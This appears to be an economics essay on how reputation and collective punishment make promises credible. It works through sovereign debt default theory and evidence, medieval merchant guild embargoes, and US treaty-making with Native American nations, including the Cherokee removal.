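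Lenders remain unprotected even if the ceiling rises over time, as long as its growth rate stays below the interest rate. The proof in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis article allows for a rising ceiling by having the government default when the present value of its debt is at its peak. If the debt could grow by 5% or more a year forever, there might be no such peak, and the government could keep paying its old lenders with new loans in a permanent Ponzi scheme.

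Savings may not be enough if disaster strikes soon after the default. A lender who accepts a smaller payment after a bad harvest is in effect insuring the government, and a government that defaults loses that insurance. Bulow and Rogoff therefore let the defaulter buy replacement insurance with the money it no longer pays its lenders. In a companion article, *A Constant Recontracting Model of Sovereign Debt*, they find it hard to see why any foreign institution, except perhaps the banks it has just cheated, would turn away a country that pays in cash and in advance. This works only if suitable insurance is available. Cole and Kehoe cite work by Wolfgang Pesendorfer in which limits on the assets a government can hold leave it exposed to some risk after a default, and fear of that risk may be enough to make it repay.

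Reputation binds only a party that needs something only its partners can supply. In the condition for keeping a promise, foreign savings raise what the dominant party earns in each period after a breach (p) until it is at least as large as what it earns by honoring the promise (h). Third-party punishment doesn't help, even if every lender in the world takes part, because a government that no longer wants to borrow loses nothing when lenders refuse it. A mining company with rare skills is in a better position than a bank because the government cannot replace those skills with foreign savings.

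### Banks that can also cheat

In Bulow and Rogoff's model, a government that defaults can still trust its foreign bank and its insurer to pay what they owe it. But if courts can't make a government repay a bank, they may not enforce the bank's debts to the government either. Kehoe and Cole (1994) show in *The Role of Institutions in Reputation Models of Sovereign Debt* that reputation's power to support debt depends critically on whether bankers can default on governments. Kletzer and Wright assume that nobody can commit, so every payment in their model is voluntary.

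The borrower in the model has an unsteady income, and several possible lenders have steady ones. A lender pays the borrower in bad years, and the borrower pays the lender in good years. If the borrower skips a payment, lenders stop paying until it makes a payment large enough to give the original lender the whole gain from starting again. This suspension can be as short as one period, yet it hurts the borrower as much as permanent exclusion would, because either way the borrower ends up no better off than it would be on its own. Suspension is also a more believable threat, because both sides would gain by calling off a permanent exclusion and the borrower would expect them to do so.

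A rival lender might undermine the punishment for default by lending to the defaulter. Suppose the rival lends it 20 in a bad year and expects 21 back in the next good one. When the 21 falls due, the original lender can offer to resume dealings in return for a first payment of only 15, a strategy Kletzer and Wright call "cheat the cheater." The borrower is better off accepting the offer and not repaying the rival. The rival foresees this, so it doesn't lend.

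Banks may have another reason to avoid lending to a government that has defaulted. *The Role of Credit History in Sovereign Bank Lending* (2016) recounts the economist Mark Wright's argument about syndicated loans, which several banks make together. Each bank wants the others to keep trusting it as a partner, so they all punish a defaulter without having to agree to do so.

These replies explain why a defaulter might find no new lender or informal insurer, but they are less convincing when the defaulter can deposit its money in a bank. Courts in rich countries make banks repay their depositors, and a government can also buy the bonds of a state that cares about its own credit. Creditors may ask a court to seize these savings, but they are then relying on an outside enforcer.

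### When a default damages trust elsewhere

Cole and Kehoe (1997), in *Models of Sovereign Debt*, accept that governments can save safely abroad, and they look outside the loan market for a punishment that would deter default. If a default lowers trust only among lenders, the government's reputation is partial and Bulow and Rogoff are right. If the reputation is general, the default also worries a foreign company about to drill an oil well or a citizen thinking of opening a tortilla shop, because both have to trust the government not to tax away the returns.

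Suppose the government owes its lenders 105 and has promised contractors 50 for work they have already finished. It saves 155 by breaking both promises. If no contractor ever works for it again, it loses the yearly surplus from their work. At 5% interest, a loss that begins next year and continues forever has a present value of twenty times the yearly amount. A yearly surplus of 7.75 is therefore enough to make the government pay both groups, although the lenders have nothing it needs.

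To deter default, the government's other relationship has to be valuable and lasting. A second group of lenders could not take the contractors' place, because the government would default on both groups. Its gain and its loss would both double, so it would still gain from defaulting. A joint project that ends, such as a single space station, would not work either, because the value of good behavior shrinks to nothing as the project nears completion.

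The people in that relationship must also hear of the default and change their behavior because of it, but nothing in the basic model makes them do so. In an equally valid equilibrium, contractors go on working for a government that has cheated its bankers, so bankers never lend. Cole and Kehoe eliminate this equilibrium by adding a small doubt about the government's type, as Kreps and Wilson did with the chain store. People think there is a slight chance that the government hates breaking any contract. A default on anyone proves that the government is not of this type, and nobody trusts it afterward.

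Much then depends on which honest types people consider possible. If contractors think it quite possible that the government is scrupulous about paying for work but feels no duty to foreign banks, they learn little from a default about how it will treat them. Cole and Kehoe concede that some kinds of doubt would not spread from one relationship to another, but they maintain that reputation supports lending as long as one possible type hates breaking both kinds of promise. This seems too strong, because an ordinary government could default on the banks, pass for the type that always pays its contractors, and lose nothing.

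Cole and Kehoe use Peru as an example of a spillover. When Alan García became president in 1985, he limited payments on the foreign debt to 10% of exports and revoked the contracts of the foreign oil companies. Capital flight accelerated, even though lower debt payments, if anything, reduced the government's need to raise revenue by taxing investors. In 1987 García announced a plan to nationalize the banks and insurance companies, which suggests that investors had been right to worry. But he had broken his word to lenders and to oil companies at almost the same time, so the episode cannot show that default alone would have frightened investors away.

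### What default has cost

Michael Tomz's *Reputation and International Cooperation* (2007) examines lending to governments across three centuries. In his theory, investors charge a first-time borrower a high rate because they don't know what sort of borrower it is, and they lower the rate as it builds up a record of payment. As the theory predicts, new borrowers paid higher rates than established ones, and the gap narrowed as the new borrowers kept up their payments. Investors also mostly refused new loans to governments that had not settled an earlier default.

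In Tomz's account, a government's standing changes when it does something investors did not expect. A government that pays through a depression gains more trust than one that pays in a boom, and a default in good times does more damage than one in a crisis. These reactions look more like investors revising their beliefs about what type of borrower a government is than like an automatic embargo. They don't establish that governments repay because of how investors would react, since Bulow and Rogoff object that a government with savings need not care what lenders think.

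For a long time, the measured cost of default looked too small to deter governments. The IMF (2015) reports that several studies of countries that defaulted in the 1930s found that they later paid at most 25 to 30 basis points (0.25 to 0.30 percentage points) more in interest than countries that had kept paying. On a debt of $10 billion, that is at most $30 million a year.

Cruces and Trebesch (2011), in *Sovereign Defaults*, suspected that researchers had found so little because they counted every default alike, whether creditors lost 5% or 90%. They calculated the creditors' loss, known as the haircut, for 180 debt restructurings in 68 countries up to 2010 by comparing the present value of the new debt creditors accepted with that of the old debt they gave up. The average haircut was 37%, well below the average loss of 64% when American companies restructured their debts, even though those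 companies' creditors could go to court.

They then compared haircuts with later borrowing costs, using monthly bond prices for 47 countries from 1993 to 2010. The comparison included country fixed effects and year fixed effects, which remove worldwide shocks. A haircut 22 percentage points larger was associated with interest rates 1.5 percentage points higher in the first year after the restructuring and 0.7 points higher in the fourth and fifth years. It was also associated with a 50% lower likelihood of returning to the international capital market in any given year. The published article, *Sovereign Defaults* (2013), reached the same general conclusion.

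Even this penalty is small compared with what the government gains. On a debt of $10 billion, a haircut 22 points larger saves the government $2.2 billion. If it immediately borrowed the full $10 billion again and paid the first-year penalty for five years, the extra interest would come to $750 million. Higher interest alone would deter a government only if it lasted much longer or applied to much more debt. Cruces and Trebesch also warn that countries that impose large losses may be weaker in ways their controls miss, in which case part of the penalty reflects that weakness rather than a damaged reputation. But a large haircut also reduces a country's debt, which should make it a safer borrower and so hide some of the damage to its reputation.

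*Default Premium*, an IMF study, found that from 1870 to 1938, defaulters returning to the market borrowed at rates about 2.5 percentage points higher than their economic condition seemed to warrant, and about 1.5 points higher five years later. From 1970 to 2011, the figures were about 4 and 2 points. The premium remained after controlling for the size of the haircut, and it was higher for countries that had been out of the market longer. But time out of the market is an imperfect measure of punishment, because a government that issues no bonds may not want to borrow. Fourakis (2022) notes that countries that avoid default for long enough appear to lose their bad reputation.

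The larger costs may lie outside the loan market, as Cole and Kehoe's theory requires. Trebesch and Zabel (2016) found that "hard" defaults, in which the government confronts its creditors, were accompanied by falls in GDP of up to 10%, much steeper than those in softer defaults. A loss of that size would far outweigh a few percentage points of interest. Trebesch and Zabel tried to rule out that the slump caused the confrontation, but a government that bullies its creditors may also pursue other policies that harm the economy.

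### The tsar's debts

In February 1918, three months after taking power, the Bolsheviks canceled all the foreign loans of the tsar and of the provisional government that had followed him, and denied that these debts bound the Soviet government. French savers were the largest group of victims, with bonds worth roughly 10 billion gold francs.

The Bolsheviks gave up less by repudiating Russia's debts than it might seem. War had ruined the state's finances, so they could hardly have paid anyway. The lending countries were already hostile, and many Bolsheviks expected revolution to bring down those countries' governments too. A government with these expectations puts little value on future loans. The new US federal government had taken the opposite course after the Constitution was ratified. Alexander Hamilton pushed for it to assume the states' Revolutionary War debts, arguing, as Fourakis recounts,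 that steady repayment would let it borrow cheaply later.

When the Soviet government wanted foreign money, it became willing to discuss the tsarist debts. In October 1921, during a famine, it offered to recognize the tsar's prewar loans if the Western powers would recognize the new state and give it credit. Negotiations at Genoa the following year failed, partly because the Soviet side demanded compensation for damage Allied troops had done in the civil war. In 1927 the Soviet government offered France yearly payments over about six decades in return for new credits, but France refused.

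The Soviet state could still get some foreign credit. In 1926 German banks gave it 300 million marks in trade credit, partly guaranteed by German public authorities, and over the following decades it became known for paying its own trade debts on time. Lenders apparently distinguished between debts the Soviet government had taken on itself and those it had inherited and rejected. Its reputation for paying its own debts protected the new lenders but hurt the old ones, since a government that can get credit without paying its predecessor's creditors has little reason to pay them.

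Moscow settled old claims when it wanted to sell bonds in the West. In 1986 Britain and the Soviet Union dropped their claims on each other, and Britain compensated its claimants from tsarist money that had been in London since the revolution. In 1988 the Soviet Union sold a bond to Western investors, its first public issue abroad. In November 1996 Russia sold its own first international bond and reached an outline agreement with France, promising $400 million to settle French claims for lost bonds and property. The bondholders had lent 10 billion gold francs, and the gold in that sum was worth about $35 billion by 1996, so the settlement came to little more than 1% of what they had lent, even without counting some eighty years of interest.

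After 1991, Russia accepted the Soviet Union's foreign debts as its own. When it ran out of money in 1998, it stopped paying much of the Soviet-era debt it owed to foreign banks and defaulted on its domestic treasury bills, but it kept paying the international bonds it had issued itself. According to Cruces and Trebesch, holders of the Soviet-era debt lost more than half its value in the 2000 restructuring.

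## Medieval rulers and foreign merchants

A medieval merchant who sold goods abroad had to bring them, and often himself, within reach of a foreign ruler. In or shortly before 1241, a Flemish merchant in Boston, England, accused an English trader of failing to repay a loan. English merchants responded by storming the Flemings' lodgings, putting six of them in the stocks and taking their silver and money. Rulers also lost from such attacks. In 1283 King Edward I remarked that many merchants were staying away from England, to the harm of the whole kingdom.

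In *Coordination, Commitment, and Enforcement*, Greif, Milgrom and Weingast (1994) studied how a ruler could credibly promise merchants safety when he was free to rob them once they arrived, or to let his subjects do it. Merchants could rarely fight back, because stone fortifications gave defenders the advantage until the fifteenth century. But they could stop coming, and the ruler would lose their tolls. The three economists argue that this threat fails when each merchant makes it alone, and that merchant guilds, the associations through which traders from a town or region acted together, made it effective. Greif develops the argument in *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State*, a chapter of a later book.

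### The hundredth merchant

Suppose x merchants visit a city each year and their trade is worth 200x − x² in total. The total peaks at 10,000 when 100 merchants come, which is the efficient level of trade. The hundredth merchant adds only 1 to it, because he mostly takes business from the other ninety-nine. After paying for guards and courts, the ruler keeps 5% of the value of the trade, or 500 a year with 100 merchants. He can also rob any merchant for a one-time gain of 40. If his discount factor δ is 0.9, a permanent yearly loss starting next year has a present value of nine times the yearly amount.

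| Merchants who stay away | Ruler's loss each year | Present value of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 9 | 4.05 | 36.45 |
| 44 | 96.80 | 871.20 |
| 100 | 500 | 4,500 |

If the ruler robs one merchant and only the victim stays away, the ruler gains 40 and loses 0.45. He still profits if eight of the victim's friends stay away too. Greif and colleagues treat each merchant as a negligible part of the trade, so in their model no fixed number of friends per victim is enough to deter the ruler.

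A boycott by everyone would cost the ruler 4,500, which is more than the 4,000 he could get by robbing all 100 merchants. Nearly all of this loss comes from merchants he may not have robbed, the third parties in the earlier condition for keeping a promise. If r(x) is his yearly net revenue and G is his gain from robbing one merchant, a boycott by victims alone deters him only if

G ≤ δ/(1−δ) × r′(x),

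where r′(x) is the revenue that the last merchant adds. A complete boycott deters him if

G ≤ δ/(1−δ) × r(x)/x,

where r(x)/x is the revenue from the average merchant. At the efficient level, the last merchant adds almost nothing, but the average merchant still brings in 5 a year, worth 45 in present value.

A complete boycott, however, tends to break down. Suppose the ruler robs 44 merchants and the other 56 are supposed to stay away in protest. If they return instead, each will do 144 worth of trade a year rather than 100, because there are fewer competitors. They will also be safe, since robbing one more merchant would gain the ruler 40 but cost him 4.45 a year in lost revenue, or slightly over 40 in present value. Robbing some merchants has therefore made his promises to the others believable. He gains 1,760 from the robberies and loses only 871.20 in later revenue.

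The first merchant to break an embargo can get especially good terms. As the only merchant in the city, he would bring the ruler 9.95 a year. Even after giving up half of that, the ruler would lose more than he gained by robbing the merchant.

### Keeping the boycott together

A guild could announce an embargo and leave its members to decide whether to obey. Greif and colleagues show that this can work if everyone expects the ruler to rob anyone who trades during the embargo. Merchants then stay away, and a ruler who expects nobody to come next year has no reason to spare the few who come now. But Greif and colleagues find these expectations implausible, because a ruler desperate for trade would want to treat embargo breakers well, and merchants would then want to come.

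The proposed solution is a guild that can punish its own members. A guild usually controlled valuable privileges at home, such as retail trade and exemption from tolls, and a merchant who lost them might lose more than the embargoed city could offer him for breaking the embargo. Under Flemish rules of 1240, anyone who defied a guild's ban could not sell, lodge or eat with the other merchants. Anyone who ignored this ostracism was fined 5 shillings.

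Genoa policed its merchants in a similar way after the ruler of Tabriz, in Persia, seized the goods of many Genoese in 1340. During the embargo that followed, a merchant named Tommaso Gentile fell ill on his way to China and took the shortest route home, which ran through Tabriz. His father had to justify the journey to Genoa's board of overseas trade. The board acquitted Gentile because illness had forced him to go that way and he had carried no merchandise.

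A ruler can gain from strengthening the merchants who might punish him. In the example, only 56 merchants can trade safely without a guild, and the ruler earns 403 a year from them. With a guild that can enforce an embargo, 100 can trade safely and he earns 500. This may explain why medieval rulers let foreign merchants organize, hold their own courts and elect consuls, even where the merchants were too weak to demand these rights.

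The case that guilds had to discipline their members is weaker than the case that merchants had to act together. In *Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade*, von der Fehr and Harbord (2011) show that an embargo can hold without such discipline if the guild promises to lift it once the ruler pays compensation. If the ruler has robbed one merchant and the guild demands 45, he prefers to pay, because paying restores revenue of 500 a year, while a lone embargo breaker can offer him at most 9.95. He would also rob the embargo breaker, because the guild will not defend a merchant who defied it. Merchants who foresee this stay away without any threat from the guild, although the guild still has to control its membership.

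Von der Fehr and Harbord also find that whether a boycott by the victims alone deters a ruler depends on how he profits from mistreating merchants. In the original model, he saves the average cost of protecting a merchant. If he saved only the extra cost of protecting the last merchant, the victims' boycott would deter him as well as a guild could. But von der Fehr and Harbord agree that such a boycott fails at the efficient level of trade when the ruler takes the merchants' goods, as he does in the example.

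### The embargoes of Bruges

German merchants in Bruges, the great market town of Flanders, belonged to a Kontor, a trading office run by elected aldermen. In 1252 the town granted the merchants extensive privileges, which it then repeatedly violated. In 1280 the Germans and most of the other foreign merchants moved their trade to Aardenburg, and two years later Bruges agreed to new terms.

Bruges then kept its word to the Italians and Spaniards but not to the Germans. Greif thinks the city had learned which groups could sustain an embargo on their own. The Kontor represented only the Germans who were in Bruges. It could not punish merchants in their home towns, so it could not stop other Germans from coming to trade while its own members stayed away.

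In 1284 the German towns embargoed Norway after Norwegians had plundered a German ship. They cut off exports of grain, flour, vegetables and beer, and posted ships in the Danish straits to catch smugglers. Bremen refused to take part, and the other towns showed that they could punish one another by shutting its merchants out of every German Kontor. The embargo caused a famine, and the Norwegians made amends.

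In 1307 the Germans embargoed Bruges again, this time without the other foreign merchants, and by 1309 they had forced the town to honor its agreements. Bruges kept the new charters, and trade in Flanders grew for the next fifty years. The Germans won more on their own than they had as part of the broad coalition of 1280, which fits the theory that discipline within the group matters, though other changes in Bruges between 1280 and 1307 could also explain the difference.

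Relations worsened around 1350, mainly because Bruges would not compensate the Germans for losses they suffered in Flanders during the war between England and France. By then the German towns were forming the Hanse, a league to protect their trade. In 1356 the league's first general assembly took control of the Bruges Kontor, and in 1358 the Hanse declared an embargo. Any town or merchant that broke it faced permanent exclusion.

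Bruges tried to divide its opponents by offering trading privileges to individual towns. Kampen, which was outside the Hanse, accepted, but Cologne, a member, refused. Merchants from some Hanseatic towns smuggled goods despite the ban. Zoomer's *‘To his utter undoing in this world’* describes how members' conflicting interests also complicated the Hanse's efforts to protect its privileges in Bruges and London.

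The embargo worked anyway, because grain ran short in Bruges. By the summer of 1360 the Flemings had accepted almost all of the Hanse's demands, according to Museumsfernsehen's *Proclamation of the Trade Boycott of Flanders*, a museum video. The count of Flanders expanded the Germans' privileges and gave them the right to sell at retail. He and the town also agreed to pay compensation. The two sides wrote the privileges in enough detail to prevent one-sided interpretations, which would also have made a later breach easier to recognize.

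Genoa had less success with Tabriz. In 1344 the city's ruler promised to repay the merchants he had robbed and to treat them well, so Genoa lifted its embargo and its traders rushed back. He then failed to protect them, and attackers killed many of them and caused losses of 200,000 lire. The embargo had made him want the merchants back, but he either did not value their future trade enough to protect them or was unable to. When a later ruler invited the Italians to return, they did not think his promise alone was enough.

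### How merchants learned whom to avoid

A boycott also requires merchants to know who has cheated. In 1261 merchants from five towns agreed to stop trading with any English wool seller who cheated one of them and refused to make amends. Each town appointed one man to judge complaints. *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) explains how a judge with no power to force anyone to pay could make such a system work among merchants who did not know one another. Its model is based on the law merchant, a body of commercial rules that merchants developed, and on the Champagne fairs, the center of European trade in the 13th century.

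In the model, no two merchants ever meet twice, and nobody sees how others have traded. If both sides are honest, each earns 1. A merchant who cheats an honest partner earns more than 1, so without further information everyone cheats. Informing every merchant about every past deal would solve the problem but be expensive. The judge therefore records only which merchants have refused to pay a judgment.

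Before a deal, each merchant pays the judge to check the other's record. If both records are clean, they trade honestly. If one cheats, the victim can pay for an appeal, and the judge orders the cheat to pay damages. The cheat can refuse, but the judge then records the unpaid judgment. Later partners who see it will not deal honestly with him, so he loses all the profit from future trade.

In one of the paper's numerical examples, cheating earns 7, a check costs one third and an appeal costs 3. Half of any payment is lost before it reaches the victim, for instance because the cheat has to sell land to raise the money. The judge orders the cheat to pay 6, which equals his gain from cheating rather than trading honestly. The victim receives 3, just enough to make the appeal worthwhile. The cheat pays because future honest trade is worth two thirds per period to him after the cost of checking,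 or 6 in present value when the discount factor δ is 0.9. If he were any less patient, he would refuse to pay, victims would stop appealing, and honest trade would collapse.

Merchants might be tempted to skip checking a partner's record and leave others to punish cheats. To prevent this, the system lets a merchant appeal to the judge only if he has checked. A merchant who does not check has no remedy, and his partner, who knows this, will cheat him. Each merchant therefore checks to protect himself, which also helps to exclude people who have cheated others. A corrupt judge could threaten to give honest merchants a bad record unless they bribed him, but Milgrom and colleagues show that the system can survive some such threats.

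### Monopolies and courts

Dessí and Ogilvie (2003), in *Social Capital and Collusion*, argue that guilds arose mainly to hold monopolies, not to protect merchants abroad. Most guilds did little or no long-distance trade, but all had exclusive rights at home and gave the ruler money or other benefits in return. Rulers liked this arrangement because tax collectors knew more about local trade than rulers did and could keep part of the revenue. A guild could instead pay the ruler a fixed sum in advance and recover it by charging its members and excluding competitors.

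They also doubt that guilds could make an embargo effective. Most major trading centers had at least half a dozen foreign guilds, which competed and sometimes fought with one another. When Pisa embargoed Sicily in 1137, the Genoese and Venetians kept trading there. When Venice boycotted Alexandria and Beirut, merchants from smaller trading powers kept goods moving.

Many of these embargoes leaked, but a leaky embargo can still harm a ruler. In the numerical example, the ruler's loss grows with the square of the number of merchants who stay away, so a large group can punish him without the help of every rival. Dessí and Ogilvie accept that a sufficiently large group could have some effect. The Hanse won in 1360 despite smuggling and the defection of outside towns, which supports this more limited claim.

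In Greif's account, guilds' monopoly profits at home gave merchants something to lose if they broke an embargo. He concedes that the Hanse later crushed competitors to protect its position, but argues that a simple cartel would have reduced trade, whereas trade grew after rulers made agreements with organized merchants. Genoese trade with North Africa, for example, never exceeded 500 lire a year before 1160 but rose to 1,057 after a security agreement in 1161. This increase suggests that merchants cared about safety, but it is poor evidence for the effect of guilds, because Greif credits the agreement's success to a political alliance between Genoa and the North African ruler. Dessí and Ogilvie say there is no evidence that merchants were safer when rulers gave guarantees to guilds rather than to individuals.

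Greif's work on the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants of the eleventh-century Mediterranean, led to a similar dispute. He argued that they kept their overseas agents honest by collectively shunning anyone who cheated one of them. In *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*, Edwards and Ogilvie respond that none of his examples shows that such a coalition existed. They argue that the traders used courts, although some also relied on a network of trusted associates. In his reply, *Contract Enforcement and Institutions among the Maghribi Traders* (2008), Greif uses a quantitative analysis of the surviving documents to argue that courts played only a marginal role. He also objects that his critics cite legal actions that did not concern trade.

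That dispute is about agents, whom a merchant might take to court. The Maghribis could not sue the ruler of Sicily when he raised their tariff from 5% to 10% around 1050. They sent their goods to Tunisia instead, and a year later he withdrew the increase.

The evidence of official enforcement is much stronger for the Champagne fairs. Edwards and Ogilvie (2011), in *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?*, find that the fair judges were officials of the counts who ruled Champagne. By the 1260s these judges could seize goods, impose fines and jail people. Foreign merchants also chose to use town and church courts, which competed with the fair judges for cases. The counts also threatened collective punishment on merchants' behalf. After some Piacenzans kidnapped and robbed Italian merchants on their way to the fairs in 1242–43, the count warned that he would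 ban all Piacenzan merchants from the fairs unless the victims received compensation.

The courts could make merchants pay one another, but this does not explain why the counts themselves did not rob merchants. Edwards and Ogilvie emphasize that the fairs earned the counts a great deal of money. When a French nobleman robbed some moneychangers on their way to a fair in 1148, Count Thibault II demanded compensation and complained that such crimes would ruin his fairs. The counts promised safety to all merchants, not just to members of particular guilds, and seem to have kept that promise because they wanted future revenue.

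Philip IV of France acquired Champagne in 1285. In 1291 he arrested Italian merchants and released them only after they agreed to large payments. In January 1297, during a conflict with Flanders, his officials arrested the Flemish merchants at one of the fairs, confiscated their goods, and sold the goods for the crown. The yearly tax revenue from five of the fairs fell from 8,383 livres in 1296 to 3,320 in 1298–99 and 1,760 around 1310. Edwards and Ogilvie point out that the growth of Italian cloth production, which some historians blame for the decline, came too late to explain the initial collapse.

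The king had risked a revenue that his predecessors had protected for more than a century. But the immediate gains from seizure may have been large, since Ypres alone lost an estimated 26,000 livres in 1297, about three times what the five fairs had yielded the year before. Later French kings repeatedly tried to revive the fairs while still restricting wool exports, and the last important group of Italian merchants left in 1350.

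## United States treaties with Native American nations

The United States signed almost 600 agreements with Native American nations between the Revolutionary War and the early twentieth century, making promises while its relative power kept rising. Merchants could deprive the French crown of tolls by staying away from the Champagne fairs, but Native American nations had less to withhold from the United States once they had sold their land. The government also came to need less and less of the land they still held.

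### What the nations had to offer

In the 1780s the new United States government had little money and almost no army, and it feared an invasion from British Canada. Native nations that stayed neutral or took the American side were therefore valuable to it, as was their trade in furs. The government also wanted land it could sell to pay its debts, and by 1790 it had concluded that buying land was cheaper than seizing it. In 1792 Thomas Jefferson complained that a few settlers intruding on Indian land could start a war costing taxpayers a thousand times what the settlements were worth, and he preferred to send soldiers against the settlers.

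The nations could also turn to rival empires, but they gradually lost these allies. France gave up its territory east of the Mississippi in 1763, Britain stopped backing the nations after the War of 1812, and Spain ceded Florida in 1819. The nations also could not sell their land to the highest bidder. A 1790 law voided any purchase of Indian land made without a federal treaty, and in 1823 the Supreme Court confirmed in *Johnson v. M'Intosh* that only the government could buy it. *The Dark Side of Efficiency* (Kades, 2000) argues that this rule kept prices low by stopping Americans from bidding against one another.

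The nations also tried to act together. According to *Governing the United States and Tribal Rights*, the army evicted settlers from treaty land in the 1780s, to no avail, and the Haudenosaunee, Cherokee, Shawnee and others responded by forming an alliance, the United Indian Nations, by 1786. The allies told Congress that no single nation could sell land without the consent of all. In 1791 a confederacy in the Ohio country killed more than 600 American soldiers in one battle. It lost a second battle in 1794, when a nearby British garrison shut its gates to the retreating warriors, and the next year its members signed away most of Ohio. No later alliance of nations lasted as long as the Hanse.

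The settler population grew from under 3 million in 1780 to 38 million in 1870. Even sparse settlement in a neighboring county made it more likely that a nation would cede its land within the decade. Settlers often moved in before a sale and left the nation to choose between selling and fighting, so higher demand did not necessarily raise the price. An 1807 law let the army remove these squatters, but the army rarely did. In 1830 Congress instead began letting them buy the land they occupied for the minimum price. The online encyclopedia Plains Humanities calls the period after 1812 a buyer's market, in which poor and crowded nations could seldom refuse to sell.

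### Measuring the terms

The political scientist Arthur Spirling measured how treaty terms changed over time in *U.S. treaty making with American Indians* (2012). He summarized the work in *US Treaties with American Indians a Product of Power Differential* (2014). Spirling collected the agreements from 1784 to 1911, including those that Congress never ratified, and made them machine-readable. He then calculated how similar each text was to every other and looked for the single scale that best captured the differences. He interpreted the scale using texts that historians already regarded as typical of generous or severe treatment. It ran from conciliatory agreements to those that demanded the most from the nations that signed.

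Spirling examined whether an 1871 reform changed the terms of agreements with Native nations. Congress ended the president's power to make treaties with them, which gave the House of Representatives more say over later agreements. He found little sign of a change after 1871. The terms had turned harsher in the 1820s, as the United States grew stronger and the nations weaker. He concludes that when one side has overwhelming power, the details of its institutions make little difference to the other.

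The scale measures only a treaty's wording, so a generous treaty that the government soon broke still counts as generous. In 1851, for example, more than a hundred California nations signed eighteen treaties that gave up about 66.5 million acres and kept about 8.5 million. The Senate rejected the treaties and kept them secret, and the nations lost the 8.5 million acres as well. The written English may also differ from what interpreters told the signers. And American power, settlement, cotton prices and hostility to the nations all rose over the same decades, so a trend over time cannot cleanly separate the effect of power from the effects of the other three.

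A nation with little bargaining power may get a bad price in its first treaty, but this is not hold-up, because no one has broken a promise to it. Hold-up began when the government returned to demand land that an earlier treaty had guaranteed, which it often did. The land in some present-day counties passed through as many as five separate treaties, laws or presidential orders.

### When the United States fought instead of buying

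*Raid or Trade?* (Anderson and McChesney 1994) treats the choice between war and purchase as a matter of relative cost. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose a piece of land is worth 100 to the settlers and 60 to the nation that owns it, and a war would cost the nation 20.

| | Settlers' chance of winning | Cost of war to settlers | Settlers' expected gain from war | Most they would pay for the land |
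|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early, nation strong | 40% | 50 | −10 | 100 |
| Later, nation weak | 90% | 20 | 70 | 30 |
| Later, army bears most of the cost | 90% | 5 | 85 | 15 |

In the first row, the settlers would lose by fighting, so the nation can hold out for at least 60. In the second, a nation that knows it has only a 10% chance of winning expects to lose 14 by fighting, so it would accept almost any offer. There is still no war, but the price is much lower.

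War becomes likely when the two sides disagree about who would win. If the nation puts its chances of winning at 60%, it expects to gain 16 by fighting and will refuse anything less. Settlers who pay for their own wars can still offer between 16 and 30. Settlers who can call on the army will offer no more than 15, so the two sides fight.

The historical pattern broadly fits this reasoning. Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio* reports that treaties far outnumbered battles in each decade from 1790 to 1840, and that battles outnumbered treaties over the following three decades. Anderson and McChesney attribute part of the change to the standing army that the United States built up during the Mexican War of the 1840s. Before then, settlers who wanted to take land by force usually had to fight for it themselves or rely on a local militia. According to a passage quoted in the Independent Institute's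 *The Not-So-Wild, Wild West*, a standing army also creates a class of soldiers "whose personal welfare increases with warfare." But the army grew just as settlers, miners and railroads were pushing into the Great Plains, where the nations fought on horseback and depended on open land for hunting. Any of these conditions could have led to more battles even if the burden of fighting had not shifted to the army.

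The number of battles is also a poor measure of how freely the nations sold. Kades accepts that the United States took few acres by direct force, but he rejects the sharp division between raiding and trading. The government mixed purchase with threats, and it encouraged settlement that spread disease and killed off game. Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Analyses of US Settlement Allowing for Coercion and Activism*, model this mix of coercion and purchase by having settlers choose a level of violence before they make an offer. In the model, settlers use violence to lower the price, and a nation that depends heavily on their economy is more likely to sell without a war. The little evidence available on prices points the same way. Wood (1992), in *The elasticity of force*, concluded from the treaties that the government had used its military superiority to pay less for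 land.

### The guarantee to the Cherokee

In the 1791 Treaty of Holston, the Cherokee gave up part of their territory, and the United States guaranteed them the rest. In 1802, Georgia gave up its claims to land farther west, and in return the federal government promised to buy out the Indian owners within the state as soon as it could do so peaceably and on reasonable terms. This promise was hard to reconcile with the guarantee to the Cherokee.

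The Cherokee remained useful to the United States for a while. In 1814 several hundred Cherokee fought under General Andrew Jackson against a faction of the Creek nation. They also did much of what federal officials had urged, taking up plow farming and adopting a written constitution in 1827. Their success made them less willing to sell land, and the constitution declared them a sovereign nation. Georgia responded by extending its laws over their land, where prospectors had recently found gold.

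Jackson became president in 1829 and told the Cherokee that he could not protect them from Georgia. The Indian Removal Act passed the House in 1830 by only 102 votes to 97. It let him offer land west of the Mississippi in exchange for land in the East, but did not authorize him to break treaties or move anyone by force. In *Worcester v. Georgia* (1832), the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws did not apply on Cherokee land. Georgia ignored the ruling, and Jackson did nothing to enforce it.

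In December 1835 a small group of Cherokee signed the Treaty of New Echota without their government's authority. It exchanged all the nation's eastern land for $5 million and territory in what is now Oklahoma. Thousands of Cherokee signed petitions against it, but the Senate ratified it with one vote to spare. In 1838 soldiers rounded up the people who had refused to leave. About 16,000 Cherokee went west in all, and by the usual estimate some 4,000 died in the camps or on the journey.

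Georgia had not signed the Treaty of Holston, but the Constitution makes treaties binding on the states. The federal government broke its guarantee first by doing nothing while Georgia took control, and then by accepting a sale that the owners had not made. It could cite a conflicting promise, a state's rights or a signed treaty to justify each step. Outsiders find such a breach harder to recognize than an open seizure, though half the House evidently recognized this one.

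### What the breach cost

By Spirling's measure, treaty terms worsened for Native nations over the century, yet the nations went on signing. American Indian magazine's *1871* counts about 368 ratified treaties between 1778 and 1868, many of them later than the removals. If broken promises had damaged the government's reputation with other Native nations, it should have had to offer them more, pay them sooner or fight them more often. Nations that distrusted the government may well have demanded more, but the shift in power outweighed any such demand.

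The evidence on war is more mixed. Access Genealogy, a family-history website, reproduces troop figures of 3,926 for the Cherokee removal and 41,122 for the war against the Seminole in Florida. The Seminole war killed around 1,500 American servicemen. The fraudulent treaty signed at New Echota cannot have caused that war, because the Seminole were resisting their own removal and made their first major attack the day before the signing. But bad faith probably prolonged it. In 1837 the army seized the Seminole leader Osceola when he came to talk under a flag of truce, and the fighting continued until 1842.

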